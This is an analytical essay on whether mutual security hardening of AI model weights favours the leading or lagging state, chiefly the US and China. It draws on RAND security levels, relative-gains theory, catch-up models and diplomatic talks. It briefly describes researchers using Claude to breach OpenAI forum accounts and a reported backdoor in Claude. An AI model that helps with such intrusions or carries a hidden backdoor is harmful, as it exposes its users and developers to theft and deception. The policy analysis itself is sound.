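# Whether the leader or the laggard in AI gains when both secure their model weights

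## Model weights, hardening, and who is ahead

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and they encode most of what the model can do. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without having trained it. The weights of the most capable models therefore attract thieves ranging from criminals and terrorists to the intelligence services of rival states.

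States that build advanced AI could agree to mutual hardening, in which each uses physical, technical and personnel measures to make the model weights on its own territory harder to steal. The usual motive is fear of non-state actors, meaning terrorist groups, criminal organisations and individuals who act without a government's direction. But the same measures also keep out other states' spies, at least in part. Call the state whose developers have the most capable models the leader, and a rival whose developers are behind but still competing the laggard. The laggard loses more when spying stops working, because it has more to learn from the leader's weights than the leader has from its own. If it judges an agreement by relative gains (what it gains compared with its rival), it may turn down a deal that makes both states safer. The United States and China are the main case, though the argument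 applies to any such pair.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Training is the expensive part of building a model, and someone who steals the weights avoids that expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network. Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

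A thief who copies a model's weights also escapes the supervision of its developer, which can watch for misuse and cut people off when the model runs on its own servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it could do so partly because it oversees the system on which Claude runs. No one can cut off a person running a stolen copy this way. The same is true of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, and hardening can't protect those weights because they are already public.

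Besides weights, developers have secret techniques and know-how for making models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its 2024 work, examines these. They can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. They are also much harder to protect than weights. A weight file can sit on a few guarded servers, but a training technique exists in code, documents and researchers' heads, and an employee can give away an important one in a conversation at a party.

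Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build any. A rival state has these and a terrorist group almost certainly does not. Hardening weights therefore protects the secret terrorists could use, but a state could still steal training methods. However, weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so the two secrets are not fully separate. Both kinds of theft are channels of diffusion, the part of a laggard's progress that comes from the leader's knowledge. Other channels include published research and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its abilities without access to its weights.

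### Five levels of protection

Hardening is a matter of degree, usually measured on a scale of five security levels that RAND built from interviews with about thirty experts in government, information security and AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level is the protection that should defeat the class of attacker with the same rank.

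| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough upper limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
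| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million, with state backing |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The measures grow more intrusive with each security level. At SL3, a developer restricts who can access the weights and makes those people work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system. These limits work because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes more than eleven days to copy out, which gives somebody time to notice. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except where the developer needs them to serve customers. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security,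 up from two at SL3.

If the scale is right, a developer at SL3 should be able to keep out a well-resourced terrorist organisation but would remain vulnerable to a determined state. The scale is less certain at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

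RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy. Since then Thiergart, in the talk *Security*, has estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She called this an informed guess, because developers don't state their levels publicly. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also found that security levels and commitments vary between developers. Work on SL5 has begun, including *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which draws on the American government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

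A recent break-in gives some reason to doubt the more favorable estimates of security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in late July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a security company, got into some OpenAI users' accounts through a flaw in the software of OpenAI's community forum. Some accounts belonged to OpenAI employees and had links to internal email. The researchers, who were looking for flaws to report, used Claude and needed less than three days; one estimated that he would have needed two or three months without it. Three people working for three days is near the bottom of RAND's scale of effort. They did not reach any weights, and the forum is far removed from the servers that hold them, but access to employees' accounts is a plausible first step toward those servers.

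There is even less evidence about China. According to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most publicly known Chinese frontier models are open-weight and therefore unprotected. A Chinese promise to harden security would mean little for those models unless it also limited what developers may publish.

### Three promises that go under one name

Talk of mutual hardening tends to run together three promises, and a state could keep any one of them while breaking the others.

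A state or a company can promise to protect its own weights. Anthropic has done so in its ASL-3 Security Standard, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The standard is a set of protections that Anthropic requires for models above a certain level of danger. It covers attackers including terrorist organisations, organised criminals and Anthropic's own employees, but covers state-sponsored hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic said that it expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft. In RAND's terms, this is roughly a promise of SL3. Anthropic made the promise to the public as a single company, whereas in an agreement between states, governments would have to make their developers keep it.

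In a no-theft pledge, each side promises not to steal the other's model weights. The closest precedent on record between the United States and China is the understanding that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its own companies a commercial advantage. An intelligence service that copied weights for military use could argue that this wording did not cover it, so a pledge about weights would need different wording.

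Rivals could also help each other secure their weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI developers, and that engineers build a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold weights. Both proposals are meant for cooperation within a country or among friendly institutions. Between rivals, the equivalent would be for Washington to warn a Chinese developer that a criminal group was inside its network, or to share the design of such a module.

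Mutual hardening, strictly defined, means only that each state promises to protect its own weights. A state could keep that promise fully and still try to steal its rival's weights, and intelligence services would presumably expect this of each other. The laggard loses its chance of stealing the leader's weights because the leader's security has improved. Under a no-theft pledge, the laggard would agree to stop trying, and the leader would have to take that largely on trust. Security assistance is different again, since a leader that explains how to secure a data centre also reveals something about how it secures its own.

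### How far behind China is

American officials put China some months behind the United States, and not everyone in the industry agrees that the gap is still that large.

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, put China three to six months behind the United States. Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. Both figures appear in The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, a Reuters story from September 2026. They aren't evidence of a widening gap, because Sacks was judging China overall and the Commerce Department was assessing a single model. The story also reports that industry leaders increasingly describe the two countries as neck and neck. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, said in August that he would not be surprised if Chinese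 developers began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. His forecast isn't based on a measurement, and his business benefits from open models.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, makes a more modest claim for its best open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to CBS News, the company concedes the overall lead to Anthropic and OpenAI but says K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. In a November joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also describes Chinese open-weight models as near-frontier, and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is correct, comparing finished models makes Chinese developers look stronger than they would be on their own.

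A gap in months can also mislead about what a laggard would gain from theft. "Eight months behind" presumably means that the model performs about as well as the best American models did eight months earlier. It doesn't measure how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing. That could take less than eight months, because followers can study what leaders have already shown to work, or more if the follower is short of advanced chips, whose export to China the United States has restricted since 2022.

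One state need not lead in every area. Delangue thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models, and Moonshot claims to lead in one kind of programming while admitting that it trails overall. An American developer might therefore learn something from a Chinese company's unpublished weights. Still, if the officials' estimates are right, the United States would lose more from the theft of its best model than China would from the theft of its own.

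### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak involved a known intelligence operation.

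The position seems to have held into the autumn of 2026. Around the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. Few cases are known of malicious actors stealing weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story about the letters. "Few" allows for some thefts, but Alper names none. Khanna's request suggests that the companies have told even Congress little about such attempts.

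The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of this class go undetected for years. Citing an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese intelligence capabilities "probably already provide access" to American developers' most important secrets, including weights. He is arguing for stricter government control and gives no example of stolen weights, so his claim is about what China could do, though it may well be right. Anyone estimating what a laggard would lose by giving up theft has to do so without knowing how much it steals now.

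Khanna's letters raise two fears: that a hostile non-state actor with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could use them to wipe out the American lead. If an agreement required both the leader and the laggard to harden their weights against non-state actors, would the laggard lose so much that it would refuse the agreement or abandon it later? Or is the shared danger large enough, or the laggard's loss small enough, for the agreement to last?

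## The case that hardening favours the leader and drives the laggard away

The argument that the laggard would turn down mutual hardening has four premises:

1. Stolen weights flow mainly from the leader to the laggard, because the leader has the better models.
2. Hardening closes that route.
3. The laggard loses more when the route closes than it gains in protection from terrorists.
4. A state that expects to lose by an agreement refuses it, or signs it and cheats.

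The argument depends mostly on the claim that the laggard loses more than it gains from hardening. The laggard is almost always the one that gains from theft, and few people would dispute that governments avoid deals they expect to regret. But nobody has measured well how much stolen weights help a laggard, or how much hardening reduces the danger from terrorists. If stolen weights help little, or hardening reduces that danger enough, the argument fails even if the rest of it is right. The leader can also harden without anyone's consent, so the laggard's loss counts against an agreement only if the leader would otherwise have left its weights exposed.

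### Who has something worth stealing

No public tally shows who steals weights from whom, so the claim that the laggard mainly steals from the leader rests on incentives. If American officials are right about the US lead, the more valuable targets are usually American. The Chinese habit of publishing weights widens the imbalance, because American spies have little reason to steal files that anyone can download.

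A 2026 accusation from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also fits the pattern. According to the Los Angeles Times, the office wrote in a memo that Chinese actors were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American frontier models. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. Distillation doesn't require stolen weights, so the memo is only indirect evidence about theft, and it comes from one of the rivals.

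How far hardening stops the laggard from stealing weights depends on the security level. An agreement aimed at terrorist organisations would call for something like SL3, which in theory would leave the laggard's spies much of their access. Someone who thinks hardening favours the leader would answer that the laggard can't count on keeping that access. Tighter access rules and limits on copying make every operation harder, whoever runs it, and a developer that has reached SL3 is closer to reaching SL4. A laggard signing a long-term agreement therefore has to consider how far the hardening will eventually go.

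### When a smaller gain counts as a loss

The laggard might refuse mutual hardening even if it came out ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection from terrorists is worth 5 to each state. Hardening also stops the laggard from stealing the leader's secrets, which adds 3 to the leader's gain and takes 3 from the laggard's. The leader then gains 8 and the laggard gains 2. The laggard would accept if it counted only its own gain, but it may well refuse if it compares itself with the leader, which pulls 6 further ahead.

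This is the problem of relative gains, which political scientists debated for years before anyone applied it to AI. Liberal institutionalists held that states can cooperate without a government above them, and that international institutions help them do so. Grieco (1988) replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* that they had misread the realists, and so had misunderstood why the lack of a world government makes states unwilling to cooperate. Like the institutionalists, realists worry about cheating, but they also worry that a partner could keep every promise and still end up stronger. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) summarise modern realism in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* as the claim that fear of others benefiting more is a frequent obstacle to cooperation.

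A simple way to write the comparison is U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference. In the invented example, the laggard's U is 2 − 6k, so it accepts if k is below one third and refuses if k is above it.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) observed that scholars had generally traced the dispute between the two schools to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's game-theoretic model, a state's concern for relative gains changes with the constraints it faces, and many of the differences between the schools appear as special cases. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post that draws on Powell, argues that the strength of this concern, represented here by k, depends on the state's security environment,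 for example on whether attackers have the advantage over defenders. On this view, a strong concern for relative gains needs to be explained rather than assumed.

For AI, k should be large if a lead of some months could give one side a military or cyber advantage that the other couldn't answer in time, and small if the lead mostly brings in customers. There is some reason to think k has grown. The Los Angeles Times reports that people across industry and government see Mythos, a model Anthropic unveiled in 2026, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. If they are right, being behind threatens a side's security as well as its revenue.

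According to Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, worry about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. One plausible reason is that a state that rejects a deal to hold back one rival may fall behind all the others that accept. Snidal also argues that the worry matters much less if the underlying situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected.

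The number of competitors does little to ease concern about relative gains here, because the contest at the frontier is for now largely between two states. The type of game gives more reason for optimism. A no-theft pledge does look like a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would like the other to stop stealing while it continues. Mutual hardening doesn't, because, leaving aside the cost, a state is better off protecting its own weights whatever its rival does. The part of the bargain that the laggard dislikes is the leader's hardening. If Snidal is right, concern about relative gains should be less of an obstacle to mutual hardening than to a no-theft pledge.

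In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the realist arguments, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal answered with an additional proof that concern about relative gains fades as the number of states grows. That proof doesn't help much in the two-state case, where Snidal and the realists already agreed there is a problem.

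### Months lost

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to turn the laggard's loss into months. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laggard that advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month. Diffusion adds a share δ of the gap G between the two states' capabilities, so the laggard learns a lot from the leader when it is far behind and little when it is close. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by a + δG a month, and the laggard catches up after

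T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u is what the laggard gets from diffusion divided by what it gets from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the laggard is getting four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. Catching up takes about twice as long as a six-month lead, the middle of that range, because the lead measures how long the laggard would need at its present speed, and the laggard slows down as it approaches the halted leader. Diffusion fades, leaving only its own slower research. For catch-up to take exactly twice the lead, u must be about 3.9, which makes δ about 0.13. At first, then, diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap per month and the laggard's own research only about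 3.4 percent, so roughly 80 percent of its progress comes from the leader.

If security halves diffusion, with δ at 0.066 and u at 1.96, catch-up time rises from 12 months to 16.3 months. With δ near zero, the laggard has only its own research and needs about 29.5 months to catch up.

In Gan's accelerating version, computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. Halving diffusion in this version gives 14.9 months, because the laggard's own research speeds up and makes up part of the loss. Gan also tested two hardware restrictions in this version. Halving the growth of the laggard's research capacity gives 13.3 months, and cutting the speed of its research by a quarter gives 13.5. The comparison is rough because the cuts differ in kind and size, but a laggard that already resents export controls on chips could conclude from these numbers that tighter security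 would hurt it more.

Under mutual hardening, however, both states keep building models. In Gan's constant-speed equations, if the leader moves at a steady speed ν that exceeds the laggard's own research speed a, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. Halving δ doubles that gap, so a laggard that had been holding steady at six months behind would drift toward twelve, with half of the change coming in about the first ten months. If the leader then halted, catching up would take 24 months. Gan doesn't report these figures, but they follow from his equations, and they make the laggard's position look considerably worse than the 16.3-month figure does.

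Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and its two inputs are forecasters' judgments. Nobody has measured δ; Gan inferred it from the lead and the catch-up time, and the estimate changes a lot with the lead. The table keeps the catch-up time at 12 months and varies the lead. The diffusion shares are Gan's, and the last two columns apply his constant-speed formula to each case.

| Lead | Share of the laggard's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if diffusion halves | Catch-up time with almost no diffusion |
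|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 18.6 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 16.3 months | 29.5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 14.5 months | 19 months |

A bigger problem for the argument is that weight theft is only one channel of diffusion, and hardening leaves the others largely open. If theft made up a quarter of diffusion and hardening stopped all of it, catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 13.8, and a laggard in a continuing race would slip from six months behind to eight. If theft made up a tenth, catch-up time would rise to 12.6 months and the laggard would be 6.7 months behind. The true share is unknown, though studies of the returns to past espionage give some guide.

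The model also treats diffusion as steady, whereas stolen weights arrive all at once and then go out of date. An average rate may therefore understate the value of a single well-timed theft, especially to a state that wants a particular capability now and cares less about its long-run position.

### What the laggard will pay

Gan then asks when two rivals would sign and keep an agreement to a mutual pause in building more capable models, with monitoring to catch secret work. His numbers are specific to that pause, so they don't apply to hardening weights, but one of his conditions does.

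In Gan's example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, so each gains 1.5 from a joint pause. If one state secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Gan chose these values and doesn't claim to have estimated them. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27 for every unit of intensity, where one unit means one expected finding per month. Neither state will accept a loss greater than its gain of 1.5, so the intensity can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterring a secret advance at the start of the pause requires an intensity of at least 0.032, so a deal is possible.

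The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a laggard that breaks out of the pause late can catch the halted leader faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.7 months after two years. Because the leader has less time to react, deterrence requires more monitoring, and after month 18.9 that monitoring costs more than the states gain from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

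When the two states gain different amounts, the one that gains least limits how burdensome the agreement can be. In Gan's basic example, the two sides would share control equally after a contested race, and the last date at which the agreement holds is month 18.9. If the leader would instead get 55 percent of control, the laggard's gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.44, a breakout becomes more tempting, and the last date moves up to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it moves up to month 2.9.

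That condition also applies to the hypothetical hardening deal, in which the leader gained 8 and the laggard gained 2. If guards, audits and inspections reduce each side's gain by 3, the laggard would lose 1 overall and so rejects the deal, although the two states together would gain 10 − 6 = 4.

 

If the laggard would lose from the deal even before counting the expense of security, the deal leaves it worse off however small that expense is. The leader could still make the deal worthwhile by paying part of the laggard's costs or by conceding something else the laggard wants. The argument is therefore strongest against an agreement that offers the laggard only protection from terrorists.

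A laggard that dislikes mutual hardening will probably refuse the deal or ask for a lot in return, rather than agree and then cheat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argues that states typically bargain first over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. Under a no-theft pledge, the laggard has an obvious way to cheat, which is to keep stealing. If it cheats on mutual hardening by neglecting its own security, it saves some money, but the leader's weights stay protected.

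The laggard may also worry about what the leader will do later. Powell (2004) deals with bargains that break down because one side can't commit to honouring them, which can happen when relative power shifts quickly and by a large amount. A leader that is twelve months ahead might demand things that it couldn't demand at six, and a promise made today not to do so would be hard to enforce. Whether six more months count as a large shift depends on what the leader can do with its lead.

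A laggard could also fear that any protective hardware from the leader contains a deliberate, hidden flaw that would let the leader steal the weights. In *Part III*, a report on AI chips that could prove to outsiders how their owners use them, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the hardware together, or that each could build the enclosures that protect the other's chips. Either might work, but would add to the cost of a deal that the laggard may already find too expensive.

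### What happened in Geneva

American talks with China about the dangers of AI give some evidence of how a laggard reacts. After a high-level discussion in Woodside, California, the two governments authorised talks that began in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally regards any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

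According to American accounts, China's objection is roughly that runaway AI is a theoretical danger, while the export controls Washington uses to hold China back are a present one. In this view, warnings about the extreme frontier have little to do with what China is building, because its priority is to use AI in manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that the Chinese see several races where Americans see one. The newspaper adds that China could argue in future talks that American companies are the ones pushing the world toward a dangerous frontier. The people it quotes on these points are American, and Chinese officials might explain their reasons differently.

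The Geneva talks support the claim that a laggard distrusts limits proposed by a leader. They are weaker evidence about mutual hardening, because the dispute there was over runaway AI and export controls, and a government can doubt that AI will escape control while still taking the threat from terrorists seriously. When the talks turned to export controls, China may have had no interest in limits, or it may have been stating what it wanted in exchange for accepting them, as Gan's participation condition would predict for the side that gains least.

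If China cares more about applications than about reaching the frontier first, a slower route to the frontier would hurt it less, and the relative-gains worry would shrink. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China cares so little about being first. He says that China did not mean to fall behind, and that leaders of its top laboratories have complained openly about their shortage of computing power. Some have said they may never catch the Americans. A laggard short of computing power would have good reason to value stolen weights, because it would not need to train the model itself.

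Sullivan's account doesn't hold for every limit. In November 2024, in Peru, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. He called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement may have been easier for the side that was behind to accept because it didn't cut off any source of knowledge about how to build better models.

The leader is suspicious too. Remler urged the Trump administration to be realistic about AI diplomacy, and the newspaper describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions. Washington has come to believe that earlier agreements, on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage. If a laggard needs compensation before it will sign, American politicians may be unwilling to give it. Aalok Mehta, also of the Center for Strategic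 and International Studies, said before Trump's 2026 visit to China that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. By then, however, alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving plans for an emergency channel.

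## The case that a shared fear of terrorists is enough

Supporters of mutual hardening can accept that an end to spying hurts the laggard more than the leader. They argue that a terrorist group with a stolen frontier model would endanger both states, and that each would rather give up some espionage than live with that danger. On this view, American and Chinese officials wouldn't have to trust each other or stop competing, as long as both feared terrorists enough.

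### Keeping third parties out

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI since 2019, in which experts talk without negotiating for their governments. Four participants, two from each side, wrote essays on whether the United States and China could work together against non-state actors.

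Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, wrote *AI risks from non-state actors*, the essay that the others answer. He points out that a few hundred dollars now buys access to models that outperform all but the best human programmers. He worries most about biological weapons, where a model without safeguards could guide an amateur through obtaining materials and making a pathogen. He proposes that the two countries agree on what their models should refuse to help with, so that terrorists can't switch to the more permissive country's systems. They could also share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and set up emergency channels in case a group attacks one country and makes it look like the other's work. Chan notes that the two countries have cooperated before, to a limited degree, on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

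Chan doesn't propose securing model weights, but his first two ideas depend on it. A model's refusals do little good once a thief has a copy and can train them away, and the developer can't report misuse of that copy because it can't see how the thief uses it. Anyone persuaded by Chan's reasons for cooperating therefore has a reason to want the weights protected.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, agrees that working against such groups would make both countries safer, so neither would be doing its rival a favour. Qi wants cooperation to begin with small, practical steps on specific dangers and to leave room for economic development. To that end, Qi prefers better institutions and technical safeguards to "broad limitations on capability diffusion". Hardening is narrower than such limitations, since it protects particular files. A laggard might still object to it on the same grounds,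 because theft is one way capabilities spread.

Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese participant, offers the most important idea for mutual hardening. Zheng thinks cooperation against non-state actors is easier than cooperation on military or economic matters because neither country has to hold back its own AI. Both want to deny third parties the most dangerous capabilities and the "enabling inputs" behind them. Zheng therefore sees this as a problem of technical governance and risk management, with little bearing on the balance of power between the two countries.

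A shared fear of terrorists seems to be enough for some measures. If both countries required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers, terrorists would find it harder to make a pathogen. The requirement would not move either country's AI developers closer to the frontier or further from it, so neither country would have reason to worry that the other had gained more.

Weights are a harder case for Zheng's argument. They are clearly an enabling input, but denying them to third parties also partly restrains the rival. The laggard therefore still loses something, and the shared interest has to be large enough to outweigh that loss.

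Zheng also doubts that two countries are enough. In Zheng's account, the nuclear non-proliferation system kept weapons from terrorists through tight controls on materials, requirements that governments regulate institutions on their territory, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks AI is too cheap, too commercial and too widespread for that system to be copied directly, and warns that malicious actors will look for the least regulated country. The weights of the best unpublished models are less widespread, since only a few companies hold them. But one of the leaks RAND counted came from Mistral, a French company, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have covered it.

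Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but isn't sure they will be enough. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprints that make other arms control easier, and no one has found a good way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon expects measures against non-state actors to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using their technology against one another, so he suggests that China and Taiwan find a formula for coexistence. If he is right, fear of terrorists can't sustain an agreement until the wider rivalry eases. But his doubts apply less to mutual hardening than to most arms control, because a state gains from protecting its own weights even when it can't check on its rival.

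### When the fear outweighs the theft

The laggard should accept mutual hardening if the terrorist harm it prevents is worth more than the theft the laggard gives up:

p × r × D > s × E

On the left, p is the yearly chance, without hardening, that terrorists steal weights and use them in an attack that harms the laggard. D is the damage such an attack would do, and r is the share of p that hardening removes. On the right, E is the yearly value of stolen weights to the laggard, and s is the share of E that the laggard loses when the leader hardens.

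Every number in this example is invented. Suppose p is 1 percent, D is $500 billion and r is 60 percent. Hardening then prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × 500 = $3 billion of expected harm a year. Suppose also that stolen weights are worth $4 billion a year to the laggard, and that hardening halves this. The laggard gives up $2 billion to avoid $3 billion of harm, so it gains $1 billion a year before the cost of its own security and should accept.

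The table shows how much each quantity could change, with the others fixed, before the laggard only breaks even. It also shows the results for a range of values, which are invented too.

| Quantity | Starting value | Break-even value | Range | Laggard's yearly net gain across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack (p) | 1% | 0.67% | 0.05% to 5% | −$1.85 billion to +$13 billion |
| Damage (D) | $500 billion | $333 billion | $100 billion to $2,000 billion | −$1.4 billion to +$10 billion |
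| Share of the chance removed (r) | 60% | 40% | 20% to 90% | −$1 billion to +$2.5 billion |
| Value of stolen weights (E) | $4 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion to $12 billion | +$2.5 billion to −$3 billion |
| Share of theft stopped (s) | 50% | 75% | 20% to 90% | +$2.2 billion to −$0.6 billion |

The chance of an attack, p, moves the result most because it is the quantity people could be most wrong about. Halving p, r or D has exactly the same effect, but p is much more uncertain. No publicly known terrorist attack has involved stolen weights, so two competent analysts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred about the likelihood of one, whereas r and s can't exceed 100 percent. Supporters of the deal need p to be fairly large even though it is the hardest number to know, and opponents who assume it is tiny don't have better evidence.

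The two shares, r and s, also tend to rise together, because better security stops more terrorists and more spies. Suppose the starting values describe SL3, the level meant to stop well-resourced terrorist groups, and that moving up to SL4 raises r to 70 percent and s to 90 percent. Hardening would then prevent $3.5 billion of harm but cost the laggard $3.6 billion that it would have gained from theft. A laggard that would have accepted SL3 would narrowly refuse SL4, because the additional security mostly stops spies. People who want the laggard to sign might do better by asking for less than the best security available.

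So far the laggard has counted only its own gains and losses. If it also minds falling further behind, the weight k from the earlier discussion of relative gains raises the bar. Assume that protection from terrorists is worth the same to both states, and that the leader saves exactly what the laggard gives up. The laggard then accepts only if

p × r × D > (1 + 2k) × s × E

The 2 is there because each dollar of prevented theft leaves the laggard a dollar worse off and the leader a dollar better off, which widens the difference between them by two dollars. With the starting values, the deal fails once k reaches 0.25, meaning that a government cares a quarter as much about the difference as about its own gain. At that point the government would be indifferent, and a more competitive one would refuse.

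However, these formulas probably overstate the laggard's reasons to refuse an agreement. Terrorists who stole an American model could use it against China, so much of China's protection would come from the United States securing its own weights. The United States can do this without China's consent. If it does, China gets that protection whether or not it signs, and signing would cost it money but would not further limit its espionage.

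### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Their governments had held no official talks on the subject since Geneva two years earlier. On the eve of the agreement, the Tsinghua center published a similar appeal on its website. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, suggested that the two countries should think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors, and listed terrorist organisations' use of AI among the risks they share.

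Over the summer both governments made statements that support this position. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, which according to Xiao cover malicious use of advanced AI among other dangers. But the same month Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who later led the talks for Washington, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In July Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use". The conference chair's statement went further and called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks.

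Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, argued in September that misuse by non-state actors offered the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao also criticised Washington for wanting to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which left the United States to supply many of the proposed topics. Meanwhile, distrust had spread to security itself. Bessent had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and a Chinese government database had reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

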